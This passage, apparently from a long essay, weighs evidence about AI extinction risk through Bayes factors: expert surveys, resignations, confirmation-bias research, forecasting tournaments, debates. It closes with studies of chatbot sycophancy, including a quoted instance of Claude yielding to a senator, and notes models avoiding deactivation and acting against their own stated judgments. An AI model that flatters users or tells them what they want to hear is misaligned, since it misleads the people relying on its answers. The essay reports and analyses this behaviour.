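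That counts a little against the idea that knowledge persuades people. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change. People also can't learn much from five minutes with an excerpt. A better test would record people's estimates, randomly assign some of them to a course lasting several months, and ask everyone again afterwards. Even then, a listener would need to know whether good arguments or charming teachers had persuaded people, as with Beth and Chad.

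Sceptics, in turn, can point out that the experts who worried most were slightly less familiar with the ordinary technical tools of machine learning. Field's explanation is that these experts are more concerned with future systems than with present ones, though Marcus would presumably judge them more harshly.

The arguments can also be a selected sample. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that people have put much more effort into finding reasons to worry about AI than reasons not to. Suppose 100 people spend a year looking for reasons to worry and find ten good arguments, while ten people spend the year looking for reasons to relax and find two. A reader who counts the arguments will see ten against two and start to worry. But the second group found twice as many arguments per person, so equal effort on both sides might have produced more reassuring arguments than alarming ones.

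Readers should treat a convincing argument with some suspicion if people looked harder for support than for objections, because readers can't weigh objections that nobody has looked for. This is less of a concern when an argument is short and has few assumptions. A reader who can check every step of a proof doesn't need to ask why anyone went looking for it, since the author's motives don't affect whether it is valid. But the case for extinction is long, and some of its steps concern machines that don't exist yet, so it is harder to judge directly.

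Readers shouldn't be too suspicious of this agreement, though. Investors and AI companies would have gained a great deal from a decisive rebuttal of the arguments for extinction risk. If one were easy to find, one of them should have found it by now.

### Who speaks in public

Zeteo's collection of posts from September 2026 contains warnings from nine AI experts. The editors chose the posts because they were warnings, so the agreement among the nine has a Bayes factor of one. Someone else could have collected posts from nine experts who thought Coxon was wrong. The posts are still useful for the reasons they give and for details such as Hubinger's figure, but they don't show how common the worry is.

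The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* has a similar limitation. It lists 1,171 signatories from the leading AI companies, but not how many of their colleagues read it and decided not to sign. The letter also doesn't mention extinction. It refers to a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and some people may have signed because they were worried about cyberattacks or the concentration of power. The letter is very good evidence that concern is no longer unusual in these companies, but readers can't work out from the number of signatures what share of employees agree or how probable extinction is.

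The risks of speaking publicly can make experts seem less worried than they are, or more. According to Zeteo, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, newspaper readers will underestimate how worried they are. But employees who think the danger is overblown may also keep quiet, to avoid a quarrel with a team leader or because nobody would share the post. An anonymous survey of everyone at one company, with a high response rate, would show which kind of silence is more common.

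### Whether the warnings are marketing

Alexander rejects a different explanation for this agreement, which is that the companies profit from it. In the versions Alexander lists, talk of extinction might make a product sound powerful, distract from nearer problems such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to ban everyone except a few large firms. Alexander thinks all of these are clearly false and adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

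Experts with no stake in AI companies are worried too, which is evidence that the fear is not a sales pitch. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 were academics. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, began warning about it the same year. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, although there were only about 18 of them.

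But Alexander's claim that academics are "just as concerned" goes beyond this evidence. The 2024 survey shows that many academics are worried, but not that they are as worried as Anthropic's staff. Most people in industry don't work at laboratories like Anthropic, and those who do may have sharply different views from people who build recommendation software.

Some company leaders gave these warnings before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei discussed at length with Yudkowsky and others how to prevent AI from destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he told an interviewer he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

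Alexander also cites people who risked a lot of money when they left. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander believes Coxon also gave up millions.

A listener can work out how much evidence such a sacrifice provides. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a sincere researcher has a 95% chance of raising the alarm if AI is going to kill everyone and a 20% chance if it isn't. That warning took a listener from 5% to 20%. A researcher who is only marketing raises the alarm in either case. If the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be sincere or marketing, the warning has a Bayes factor of 0.975/0.6, or about 1.6, and takes the listener from 5% to about 8%.

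Now suppose the speaker gives up a fortune, and that one sincere researcher in five would do that but only one marketer in a hundred. The listener should then be about 95% sure that the speaker is sincere. The warning now has a Bayes factor of 4, so the listener should be at about 17%. Even proof of sincerity couldn't take the listener past the original 20%, because a sincere person can be wrong.

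A researcher who gives up money to resign and warn about AI shows that they mean what they say, but not that they have seen something their colleagues haven't. If they took the job because they were already afraid of AI, they might have raised the alarm almost regardless of what they saw there, and the Bayes factor would be near one even if they were completely sincere. The people who resign are also a selected group. A company with thousands of employees may well include a few who would give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and the colleagues who saw the same things and stayed don't get interviewed about it.

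Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, disagrees with Alexander, but most of the evidence of sincerity doesn't bear on his argument. He objects to the story told about AI rather than to the probabilities attached to it. Ball thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate. Its leaders drew on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully, he writes, that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He complains that journalists reported the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger without asking where such ideas come from, and he cites the linguist Emily Bender's concern about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

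A person who believes their own myth will happily give up shares for it. So Alexander can refute the charge of fraud without refuting Ball's charge that one story has shaped what everyone in the industry is ready to believe.

The history also weakens Ball's claim that the industry imposed this story on the public. He notes himself that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about it in 2014 and that Stephen Hawking gave regular warnings, and neither man was selling AI. Together with the discussion of 2013, this suggests that much of the influence ran from the story to the industry. The story came first, and some of the people who believed it went on to found or join AI companies.

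That order of events shows that the founders didn't invent the danger to sell a product, but it also makes their agreement less informative. If fear of superintelligence helped draw people like Amodei into the industry, finding that fear among its leaders is weak evidence that it is justified. Several of them also share an intellectual origin. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, and he said in a 2017 interview that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Newspapers now quote these people as separate authorities. They disagree about a good deal and have had years to develop their own views, but a listener shouldn't assume they reached the same conclusion independently.

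Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses on this point, since both spent decades building neural networks before they began to campaign. They also belong to a group that nobody chose for its opinions on extinction, the three researchers who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed, but the third winner, LeCun, is not, and Alexander points out that he runs a $3 billion AI company. With the figures from the original 1,000 people, two worried members and one unworried member give a combined Bayes factor of 3 × 3 × 0.78, or about 7, which would raise a listener's estimate from 5% to 27%.

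The real factor is probably lower. The three have worked on the same problems for most of their careers, so their opinions aren't independent. A writer who wants to make a point can also choose which prize to mention. But the listener knew who was in the group before learning what they thought, and all three could have turned out to be unworried.

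## Confirmation bias in the public debate about AI catastrophe

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have watched the same technology develop for decades, and they still disagree about whether it could kill everyone. Perhaps each of them is affected by *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in a way that favours one's existing beliefs. This bias makes opinions look better supported than they are. Someone who has grown steadily more certain over ten years of following AI may have ten years of evidence, or may have made up their mind in the first year and interpreted everything since as support.

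### Bias, motives and strong priors

*Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to believe what is comfortable or useful. It often goes along with confirmation bias, but either can occur alone. An engineer with shares in an AI company would like the danger to be small, and may lean toward believing it is before having any opinion to confirm. A researcher who has expected extinction for years may see every incident as further proof, even while hoping to be wrong.

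Dawson and colleagues found in 2002 that people are better at looking for contrary evidence when they want to find it. Their participants saw a rule and had to choose which cards to turn over to test it. Most people choose cards that could fit the rule and overlook the card that could break it. Only about 15% normally chose correctly, but about 50% did when the rule implied that they might die early.

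Having a strong prior is different from either bias. Clara updates correctly if evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 takes her only from 0.1% to about 1%, though she may look stubborn. She would be biased if she gave that evidence a factor of only 2 because it was alarming, but would have given equally good reassuring evidence its full weight.

### What happens when both sides read the same studies

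Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran the classic experiment on confirmation bias. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and invited back 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the method and some criticisms of it.

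Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5 on a scale from −8 to 8, and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3 respectively. Reading the same mixed evidence apparently drove the two groups apart, as supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

A later experiment used a subject closer to AI. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) reports that Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology the same accounts of the Three Mile Island accident and of a false alert that could have launched American missiles. Afterward, 54% of supporters were more supportive and 7% were less so, while 45% of opponents were more opposed and 7% were less so. Supporters may have noticed that the safeguards held, and opponents that the accidents happened at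 all. People could interpret incidents involving AI agents in the same two ways.

But these experiments asked people how far their opinions had moved, which people judge poorly. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the death penalty study this way with 118 people online and got very similar results. When researchers instead record opinions before and after and take the difference, no replication has found the two sides moving apart. The original study also had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation does happen after people read mixed evidence, but not often.

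People are much harsher on a study when they dislike its conclusion, and that finding has held up. But the study can still shift their views slightly towards its conclusion, whether they are sceptics calling an alarming study rubbish or worried researchers picking apart a reassuring one.

### How people can move apart without bias

Some ways of favouring your own opinion are plainly unreasonable. Thomas Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* describes a dogmatist who reasons that if a belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignores that evidence. A friend who thought this way once begged the philosopher C. S. Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies changed Peirce's mind about free trade. The dogmatist wrongly assumes that they will still be entitled to the belief after seeing the evidence against it. A dogmatist's opinions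 also depend on luck, because when two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist sides with whichever one they happened to consult first.

But people in these experiments usually pay more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them. Taber and Lodge found in 2006 that the people with the strongest opinions and the most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly finding fault with them. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable, because a person who doubts a conclusion has good reason to suspect a flaw in the argument for it, and someone who looks harder for flaws finds more of the real ones. Two people who read the same two studies may then each know of a flaw that the other has missed. They no longer have the same evidence, so each may be justified in becoming more confident in their original view.

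This defence is weaker for someone who knows they have checked only one side carefully. Suppose a sceptic examines five alarming papers closely, finds serious flaws in two, and accepts five reassuring papers after a quick read. Unless they have reason to think the reassuring papers are better, they should assume about two of those are seriously flawed too.

People can also diverge because their other beliefs lead them to interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both put extinction at 20% and then learn that a company has delayed a new model to make it safer. Ana thinks companies delay only when they have found something frightening, so she gives the news a Bayes factor of 3 and raises her estimate to 43%. Ben thinks a delay shows that companies can control themselves, so he gives it a factor of one third and lowers his to 8%. Both have followed the rules of probability.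 The psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp made this point in 2014 about experiments like the one on the death penalty.

Bias is hard to diagnose from outside. Little (2025) proves that if researchers know people's political party but not their actual beliefs, any motivated reasoning they seem to observe could equally come from unbiased people with different priors. A listener who hears two commentators draw opposite lessons from the same event therefore learns very little about whether either is biased.

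It would help to ask them before the event. Suppose Ana says that a delay has a 60% chance of happening if AI is going to kill everyone and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her factor of 3 is the ratio of those two chances. To be consistent, she must raise her estimate from 20% to 43% if there is a delay and lower it to 11% if there isn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, those two estimates average to her present 20%. If the company goes ahead on schedule and Ana announces that such recklessness makes her more worried, she is treating every outcome as evidence for her side.

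Another test for confirmation bias is to hide a study's result. Celniker and Ditto found in 2024 that people rated a study's methods much lower when its result conflicted with their politics and beliefs than when they hadn't seen the result. The researchers measured prior beliefs separately and found that people's preferences had an independent effect on the ratings. Someone could test AI researchers the same way by asking them to judge the design of a safety experiment before telling them its result.

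### Why both sides can feel confirmed

Rabin and Schrag modeled a person who sometimes misreads evidence against their current view as evidence for it. The person doesn't know they do this, and otherwise updates perfectly.

Suppose each piece of evidence about AI has a 60% chance of pointing the right way, and people misread half of the evidence against their view as support for it. In every 100 pieces, someone with a true view gets on average 60 that support it and misreads 20 of the other 40, so they see support 80% of the time. Someone with a false view gets 40 that support it and misreads 30 of the other 60, so they see support 70% of the time, and both people feel that the evidence mostly supports them.

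Each supporting piece of evidence should multiply the odds by a Bayes factor of 60/40, or 1.5, and each contrary piece should divide them by 1.5. Someone who starts out barely leaning towards the false view and sees ten pieces of evidence will typically see four for that view and six against, which should take them from about 50% down to 31%. But they will typically count seven for and three against, which takes them up to 84%.

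More evidence won't necessarily correct a false belief. With evidence this weak, if someone who holds the false view misreads more than one in six of the pieces that contradict it, that view will seem better supported than the true one, and further evidence will tend to make them more certain of it. If the evidence pointed the right way 90% of the time, they would have to misread more than about 44% of the contrary pieces for this to happen. Confirmation bias therefore misleads people most when evidence is ambiguous, as most evidence about extinction is.

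A listener who knows about the bias can correct for it. A person who holds a view sees support for it 80% of the time if it is true and 70% if it is false, so a report of support has a Bayes factor of only 80/70, or 1.14. They see evidence against it 20% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, so an admission of contrary evidence has a factor of 0.67, the same as if they had no bias. Seven reports of support and three admissions have a combined factor of about 0.75. A listener who starts at 50% should therefore end at 43%, slightly doubting a view that its holder is 84% sure of. Rabin and Schrag found that this can happen when a person's evidence is very mixed, although people's best guesses in their model are still right more often than not.

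They also found an exception, which is that someone who has recently changed sides is likely to be underconfident, because that person had been misreading evidence for their new view. By this reasoning, a long-standing sceptic who has just become worried deserves more weight than their own estimate suggests, and so does a long-standing worrier who has just calmed down.

People can look for signs of the bias in themselves. In this example, even someone who is certain of their view should expect only 60% of new evidence to support it. If 80% of what they read about AI seems to support their view, they are probably misreading some of it or choosing sources that agree with them.

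### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to get people who disagree about AI to persuade each other, both times several years ago. The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the institute gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

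Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert ended at a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

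They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their opinions, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This fits confirmation bias, but the forecasts also fit an honest belief that the danger will arrive late. The overestimates could arise because people who find an argument compelling may expect it to have convinced others too.

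The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who took part and was more worried than most, blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes McCluskey's complaint that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and that none of the experts McCluskey met seemed to know much about machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why it might not be. McCluskey had more success with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. After McCluskey recommended Judea Pearl's work, that person began to think the problem might be solvable.

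Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2023 article, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and felt obliged to take the lower estimates seriously. Alexander came down to 20–25%, which implies a Bayes factor of between a half and two thirds for the whole tournament. Alexander thought the sceptics' arguments were bad, so reading them made it harder to go lower. That judgement may be fair, but it is also the kind of close scrutiny that Kelly describes. A reader who started at 0.4% might have been just as hard on McCluskey.

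The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by then. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
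| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. That is some evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI improves. Multiplying the four ratios would overstate this evidence, because a general speed-up would have raised all four scores together. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so a listener can't settle the disagreement about long-run risk by following whoever scored best.

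A superforecaster who still gives a very low probability of extinction after these results isn't necessarily biased. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked the superforecasters to suppose that AI with general human-level abilities would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction risk rose only from 0.38% to 1%. They had therefore said in advance that even much faster progress than they expected would leave their estimate near 1%. Most of their disagreement with the worried experts is about what such an AI would do.

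### Eight weeks of trying to agree

For its second attempt, in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The institute first published the results in 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version.

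Over eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued, online and in video calls, about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
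| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Little of even this small convergence came from persuasion. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked into four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that people hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also didn't differ mainly about what would happen by 2030. The researchers asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR,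 then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had certain abilities to act on their own, such as avoiding deactivation. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The other two explanations had more support. The groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severely bad outcome, and the concerned gave 40%. The groups also started from different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

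That looks more like a disagreement between priors than two groups misreading the same facts, although the project was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. Years of biased reading might have led someone to either view. Participants also said that one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their peers would change their minds. If each waits for the others to change their minds first, the whole group can hold its view for longer than its evidence warrants.

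This lack of movement also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars in various fields who did joint research with their opponents. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How small biases might add up

Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of bias for several years before moving to alignment research, argues that confirmation bias makes nearly everyone in the field too confident. The argument applies to both sides. Optimists may want to look forward to a bright future, pessimists may take pride in being willing to confront the possibility of doom, and either would have to face friends and colleagues after changing their minds.

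Herd mainly argues that bias compounds. It affects which articles people read, how they judge them, what they remember, and how they frame the question. People then trust others whose views were biased in the same ways. One meta-analysis found that people chose congenial over uncongenial evidence at odds of almost 2 to 1. In studies of how people judge and remember evidence, the effects were often only around 10%. Herd turns these figures into Bayes factors, adds guesses for the stages nobody has measured, and multiplies them. By this calculation, a typical person who ought to be at 50% ends up at 86%, and a very careful one at 58%.

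Herd calls these estimates very rough, and they come from argument rather than measurement. Someone who rates a study 12% more highly because they like its conclusion has not necessarily multiplied their odds by 1.12. The people Guess and Coppock tested rated a study much lower when they disliked its conclusion, but they still changed their views in the direction of the evidence. Herd's conclusion that small biases can add up is plausible, but nobody knows how large the total bias is for AI researchers.

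The way the question is framed can affect the estimate. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed things that must all go right for people to avoid disaster, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Someone unsure about every item on a list of six might give each a 60% chance. The probability of disaster would then be about 5% (0.6^6) if disaster requires all six, but about 95% if survival does. Carlsmith and Soares gave reasons for their own numbers, but a reader who has seen only one of their lists should work through the other before settling on an estimate.

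Expertise may not protect people much from confirmation bias. Herd reports that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce it, since they also make people better at defending what they already think. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts can trust their intuition where events follow regular patterns and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback, as in chess or firefighting. Nobody gets feedback like that about extinction, which is a reason to discount confident intuitions on both sides.

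### Podcasts, talks and staged debates

Much of the public hears about AI risk from podcasts in which the host and guest already agree. Neither has much reason to look for flaws in the other's argument, and listeners who share their view come away with more reasons to hold it. As with the commentators Clara chose to follow, the speakers' agreement isn't evidence for their view, though some of their reasons may be new to the listener.

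Some hosts do invite people who disagree. In the Doom Debates episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), mathematics student Liam Robins starts with a p(doom) of 3% and doubles it during the conversation, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2. To decide how much weight to give this change, a listener would need to know how often the host's guests keep their original estimates, and whether an equally practised sceptic could have persuaded Robins to lower his to 1.5%.

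Better figures come from a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

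The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

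People tended to move toward the main speaker's position, as in the experiments by Guess and Coppock. Their initial estimates did not significantly predict who moved. If everyone had read the event as support for their own view, those who came in with low estimates should have left with lower ones. People also became more confident, especially newcomers.

The experts may have changed their views less because they had already heard the arguments and adjusted for them, as an unbiased person would. Ten people are too few to show more than that. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt that they ought to sound worried afterwards. The survey also can't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of good speaking. Testing that would require a matching event with an equally skilled sceptic, to see whether newcomers changed their views just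 as much in the other direction.

A debate gives both sides the same chance to persuade. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67% to 64%. Under the rules, that made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although almost two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. Hardly anyone may have changed their mind, or many people may have changed theirs in opposite directions. Either way, the result is better evidence of how the four debated that evening than of whether AI research poses an existential threat.

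### When biased advocates help

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that confirmation bias is less of a defect than it seems, because people reason mainly to argue with each other. People are lazy about checking their own arguments but demanding about other people's. If two people disagree and each looks only for points in their own favour, together they may examine the question more thoroughly than one person who tries to be fair to both sides.

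Gabriel and O'Connor's *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* supports part of this with computer models of groups that share evidence. Moderate confirmation bias often made a group more likely to find the truth. Without it, everyone may abandon a good idea after a few unlucky results. Slightly stubborn people keep testing the idea until better evidence comes in. A stronger form of the bias made groups worse at learning.

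Marcus and Yudkowsky may therefore be more useful to a listener as committed opponents than if each tried to be neutral. But the listener has to hear both, and something has to correct whichever is wrong. Scientists in the models can keep running experiments on the question they disagree about. In the debate about extinction, people can test many of the steps in the argument but not the conclusion, and in some circles hardly anyone disagrees.

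### What reduces the bias

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to reduce confirmation bias much. When Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the death penalty experiment in 1984, they asked some students to be as objective as possible, which made little difference. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this greatly reduced the bias. Readers who are convinced by an alarming AI experiment, or inclined to dismiss it, can likewise ask whether they would have judged its method the same way if the AI had behaved perfectly.

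Arguments also work better when they address a person's own reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human. Earlier work had attributed the effect to the chatbot choosing facts to fit each person's particular beliefs. McCluskey's one clear success in the tournament similarly came from finding out exactly what was stopping one person and recommending something to read about it, which is hard to do for a whole audience.

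Herd suggests that experts give two figures, one for their own view and one that takes other people's views into account, so that listeners don't count the same opinion twice. Experts could also write down in advance what would change their minds and by how much. Some participants in the adversarial collaboration have in effect done this by saying how much the answers to their cruxes would change their views. When those questions are settled in 2030, the institute can check these predictions against how much the participants actually change their views.

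## What a chatbot's agreement is worth

Chatbots can change people's minds, as the experiments on conspiracy theories found, and some people now treat a chatbot's answers about AI as testimony. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video in which he interviewed Anthropic's chatbot Claude about AI and privacy. It had over two million views when Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) criticised it. When Sanders objected that safeguards weren't going to come soon, Claude gave way and replied, according to IBTimes UK, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality." Claude then called a moratorium on new data centres a pragmatic response.

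Sanders may be right about data centres, but Claude's reply is hardly evidence that he is, because Claude might also have agreed with an industry lobbyist who pushed just as hard. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to say what its user seems to want to hear, and Claude knew it was talking to a senator.

Suppose a worried user asks a chatbot whether AI could kill everyone, and it agrees that the danger is serious:

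Bayes factor = chance that it agrees with a worried user if AI is going to kill everyone ÷ chance that it agrees with a worried user if it isn't

If a chatbot agrees with whoever is asking, its agreement has a Bayes factor of one, so it gives the user no reason to update. The chatbot is like the follower in Goldman's example who repeats whatever the guru believes, with the user in the guru's place.

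Real chatbots don't always agree. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on statements about language-processing research. With no special instructions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user would average 50%. A chatbot that echoed the user 43% of the time and otherwise gave its own answer would agree about that often. If its own answers were right 70% of the time, it would agree with 83% of the users who were right and 60% of those who were wrong, so its agreement would have a Bayes factor of about 1.4. If it never echoed anyone, the Bayes factor would be about 2.3.

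Its disagreement would still count in full, multiplying the user's odds by 0.43, because this chatbot disagrees only when it gives its own answer. A worried user therefore learns more when the chatbot disputes their fear than when it agrees. But the 70% is invented, and nobody can check how often a chatbot is right about extinction.

A chatbot also isn't an insider as Coxon was. Its opinions about AI come from text people wrote and from training in how to answer. They don't reliably predict even its own behavior, since a model can label an attack harmful when asked and still carry it out.

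### Siding with both people in a quarrel

A chatbot may agree with someone because it thinks they are right. Agreeing with both sides of a dispute is harder to excuse because, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out, it requires inconsistent judgements.

Naveed and Fain tested whether a model would agree with both people in a quarrel. They took 1,591 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and gave the model each one twice, once from each person's point of view. With no special instructions, its answers cleared both people of blame in 25% of the quarrels. Instructions to flatter the user raised this to 63%, while instructions to put accuracy first lowered it only to 19%.

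Leading models have this problem too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of them affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or breaking the law. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

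### Why training rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, using an approach Christiano pioneered. People compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people like being told they are right, agreeing with them scores well even when they are wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined collections of ratings that developers use in this kind of training and found that the ratings implicitly reward sycophancy.

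People seem to like agreement. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to criticise them. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

Naveed and Fain found something similar when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version. People rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.7 out of 5 and in the default version at 4.3. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. They also weren't knowingly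 choosing wrong answers, because the factual questions weren't part of their discussions.

People seem to want only so much flattery. In the same study, versions told to be more sycophantic than the default earned no better ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing. Commercial pressure may therefore keep chatbots agreeable without making them increasingly sycophantic.

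### What agreement does to confidence

In the experiment on real quarrels, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to make amends.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with the help of a chatbot, which showed them further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both their guess and the real rule, and feel that their guess was confirmed.

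| Examples people saw | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot | 5.9% | +5 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +10 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −21 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −57 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why people learn nothing from such examples. Suppose people guess each possible rule with a probability equal to their confidence in it, and the chatbot then gives an example of the rule they guessed. Taken together, the examples match what people already expected to see, so on average their beliefs don't change. But each person keeps seeing examples of their own guess and becomes surer of it.

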